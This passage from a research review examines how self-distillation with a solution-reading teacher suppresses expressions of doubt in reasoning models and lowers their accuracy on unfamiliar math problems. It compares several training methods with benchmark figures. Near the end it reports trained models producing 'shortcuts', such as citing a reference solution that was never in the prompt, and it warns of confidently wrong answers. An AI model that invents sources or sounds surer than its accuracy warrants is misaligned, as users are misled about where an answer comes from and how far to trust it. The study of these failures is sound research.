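Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in view, averaging about 2,000 tokens. They trained another copy on 800 correct answers written from the problem alone, averaging about 12,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
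|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Trained on answers written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Trained on answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every training answer was correct, so errors in the answers can't explain the collapse. The amount of training can't explain it either, since the harmful set contained only about a sixth as much text as the harmless one. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of shorter reasoning. A model that has learned to stop after 2,000 tokens may fail on a hard problem because it needs more tokens to solve it. Training on unguided answers cut to the same length, with their doubt markers left in, would help separate the two effects.

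On-policy training did less damage but tended to have the same effect. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a self-distillation method in which the teacher reads a correct solution and scores the student's own attempts. They compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. GRPO raised the DeepSeek student's AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO cut it by a relative 40% or so. The relative drop was 12% for Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on and 46% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

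When the teacher could read only the final write-up, the DeepSeek student still lost accuracy, but less. Updating the teacher along with the student made the accuracy loss worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher.

The ten markers could have missed other ways of expressing doubt, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 count such expressions. It found an average of 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

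### Penalising the words directly

Kim and colleagues tested whether losing these words causes the drop in accuracy by training the DeepSeek student with GRPO and penalising it for every doubt marker, even in a correct answer. Its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO.

This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm, because no teacher or solution was involved. It doesn't establish how much of SDPO's harm it causes. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because the ten penalised words don't cover every expression of doubt. But the penalty also disrupts correct reasoning that contains "check" or "might", and penalising ten equally common neutral words would show how much this disruption contributes to the effect.

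In one of the paper's examples, the students had to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The SDPO student correctly worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that those in the top row must add up to 8. It then left out the top-row condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The GRPO student applied both conditions, rechecked its work several times and gave the right answer, 45.

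### Why the method helped in chemistry

In chemistry, SDPO improved accuracy faster than GRPO while making answers much shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions or calculating molecular weights, and the test uses the same six. The mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests use other kinds of problems.

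They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, scores fell most after training on the smallest sets. Even after training on the full set, the student scored slightly below its starting point on AIME24 (23% against 25%), though its score on the easier AMC23 rose from 67% to 73%.

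A student can apparently answer familiar questions well without expressing doubt. A developer who tests it only on questions like those in training would therefore see better accuracy and answers that take less compute, but would miss the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

### Fewer words of doubt and worse calibration

These experiments measured accuracy and words of doubt, but not calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. After training on the solution-guided answers, the DeepSeek student solved 20% of AIME24 instead of 55%. It would be perfectly calibrated despite the lower accuracy if it now gave its answers with 20% confidence, but badly overconfident if it still gave them with 55%. Kim and colleagues describe wrong answers given with unwarranted confidence as a risk, not a finding.

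They did measure the model's entropy, which is how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. SDPO lowered the DeepSeek student's average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, so the student became more certain of its next token but less accurate. This suggests overconfidence, though entropy measures certainty about the next token rather than about the answer. For Qwen3-8B without long reasoning, entropy hardly changed (0.100 to 0.099).

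Entropy can also be a misleading measure of diversity. Robert and Qader cite a study in which self-distillation gave Qwen3-8B higher entropy but less varied solutions than reinforcement learning did. Its average success rate rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Doubt words are a poor measure of confidence. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that when reasoning models questioned a step although no error had come to light, the reasoning was wrong in only 24.4% of cases, on average over four models. But when the researchers cut off failed answers partway, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue, about 15% of them reached the right answer. "Wait" seems to prompt the model to look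 again more than it reflects how sure the model is.

Users may never read these words, because companies often hide the reasoning. They are affected if the final answer omits a needed warning, or if the model answers when it should decline. The distilled models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* had the second fault, seldom declining questions about events after their training data ended. However, that study doesn't isolate the effect of a teacher that reads the solution. Distillation doesn't have to damage calibration. Robert and Qader credit MiniLLM, an earlier method based on the reverse KL, with improving it.

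### Lost checking and self-correction

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the solution itself does the harm. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own attempts, with the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher. The student's average accuracy on three mathematics contests rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher read only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also read the solution. Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference, because both runs used the same student, teacher and training procedure. But the contests contain only 90 problems in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

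When the teacher was a copy of the student that could read the full solution, the student's accuracy fell to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%. Four other reasoning models also lost between 0.8 and 5.7 percentage points. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained students did as well as the original models or better, but with a limit of 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, most did worse. When Kaur and colleagues switched off long reasoning during training and turned it back on for the test, Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely changed (59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training).

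The students also used fewer words associated with checking, backtracking and hedging, though much of the drop came from writing less overall. Per 1,000 tokens, checking words fell by 17% across the five models, but backtracking words fell by only about 2% and hedging words by 4%. The change was larger for the student of the bigger teacher. That student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens when its teacher had read the solution and 3.79 times when the teacher hadn't.

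Kaur and colleagues also had both versions of that teacher score the same student text. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". The teacher with the solution gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability that the student did. An ideal teacher would encourage the student to recheck its work after a mistake. If this example is typical, the real teacher discourages doubt even when it is warranted, and part of the loss of accuracy comes from a flaw in the teacher. Kaur and colleagues say their measurements don't establish the cause.

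### Information that the student can reconstruct

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe to show the teacher if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs it will have when deployed, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. They take this rule from robotics, where a camera-only car can recover much of the teacher's map from its images.

The rule distinguishes a map from a hidden pedestrian, but it's harder to apply to a solution. Whether a student can reconstruct a solution depends on the problem, the student and how the student reasons. A model often reaches a hard answer by trying an approach, noticing that it fails and going back. If training discourages those habits, the student may no longer be able to reconstruct a solution that it could have reconstructed before.

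*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) in effect shows that the rule is also too strict. Shrestha and Tessier trained Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning, using a teacher that read either the correct solution or the solution to a different problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the correct solution and to 67.6% with the unrelated one. No student could reconstruct the unrelated solution, yet giving it to the teacher did no harm, presumably because it contained little information about which steps were right. As with the teacher that passes every van slowly, what matters is whether the teacher's behaviour depends on the hidden information.

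This result also makes gains from self-distillation hard to interpret. Shrestha and Tessier suggest that training may bring back reasoning habits that the model already had, so a higher score doesn't show that the student learned anything from the solution.

Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, though they acknowledge that their evidence is incomplete. Kaur and colleagues found the opposite order in self-distillation. Showing the answer alone kept students close to the original model, while showing the full solution did more damage. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' first experiment, written-out reasoning suppressed doubt far more than a short write-up did.

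### What a perfect teacher can pass on

The task of writing identical digits, described earlier, is an extreme case of a teacher whose advantage doesn't transfer. *PAST* proves that such a task exists for every answer length of two or more digits, so a teacher that always succeeds can have a student that almost always fails. The proof doesn't show that this always happens. The hidden digit is also an unusual kind of privileged information, because it has nothing to do with the problem.

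*PAST* also proves when teaching helps. Averaging over the hidden cases cancels changes that point in opposite directions, but keeps a change that all the cases share. Suppose the teacher raises the probability of starting with a diagram by 0.3 in every case, and starting this way raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The student keeps the whole change, and its success rate rises by 6 points. In the digit task, by contrast, the teacher's changes cancel out completely.

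*PAST* builds on this by giving the teacher more information, so that it reads the student's complete attempt as well as the solution. The teacher is also trained to solve the problems that the student failed while staying close to how the student writes. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 42.8% with ordinary self-distillation and 43.4% when the teacher saw the attempt but didn't get the extra training.

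### Designs that show the teacher less

The more common remedy is to limit what the teacher reads. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses two views of the solution. One teacher reads the first half, without the answer, and the other reads all of it. The student's target starts from the first teacher and moves part of the way towards the second:

$$\log q = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,\big(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}\big) - C.$$

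The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.6. Suppose the half-view teacher gives "wait" a probability of 20%, the full-view teacher gives it 1%, and the only alternative is to carry on. The target for "wait" is then about 3.5%, which is more doubt than the full-view teacher expresses but far less than the half-view teacher does.

Averaged over seven tests of mathematics, code, science and medicine, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.2% before training, 65.2% with the half view, 67.9% with the full view and 70.3% with the combination. Showing the teacher less was therefore not enough by itself to beat the full view. The combined method's mathematics scores also look inflated, because they match the scores from the best value of $\lambda$ for each test. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, accuracy on MATH500 was 71.6%, about the same as with the full view.

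Zhang also counted "shortcuts", in which a student relies on information it doesn't have. In one example, a trained model appealed to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Citing a source the user never supplied is closer to a safety failure than leaving out a "maybe". At the end of training, the full-view student produced 23 shortcuts and the combined method's student produced 18. Averaged over the whole run, the counts were 13.0 and 7.5.

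Robert and Qader review several other designs:

- One shows the teacher hints about the steps instead of the solution. In a comparison with a stronger model as teacher, hints gave 71.3% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.0% for no extra information and 59.5% for the final answer.
- Another varies how much of the solution the teacher reads as the student progresses. It raised accuracy by 1 to 2.3 points.
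- A third gives the teacher a list of what a good answer should contain. The student's solutions stayed varied and its entropy rose, but accuracy improved only modestly.
- Purified OPSD estimates which parts of the teacher's advice come from the answer alone, by showing a teacher the answer without the problem, and removes them. The student's doubt markers stayed stable.

Robert and Qader report an effect on expressed doubt itself only for Purified OPSD. The other results concern accuracy, variety or entropy, any of which could improve while the student still sounded too sure.

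Keeping expressions of doubt in the teacher's answers may not be enough to preserve the student's accuracy. Kim and colleagues asked a teacher that could still see the solution to reason in full detail and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its doubt markers rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer. The student did slightly better than one taught without the request, but still lost much of its original accuracy on AIME24.
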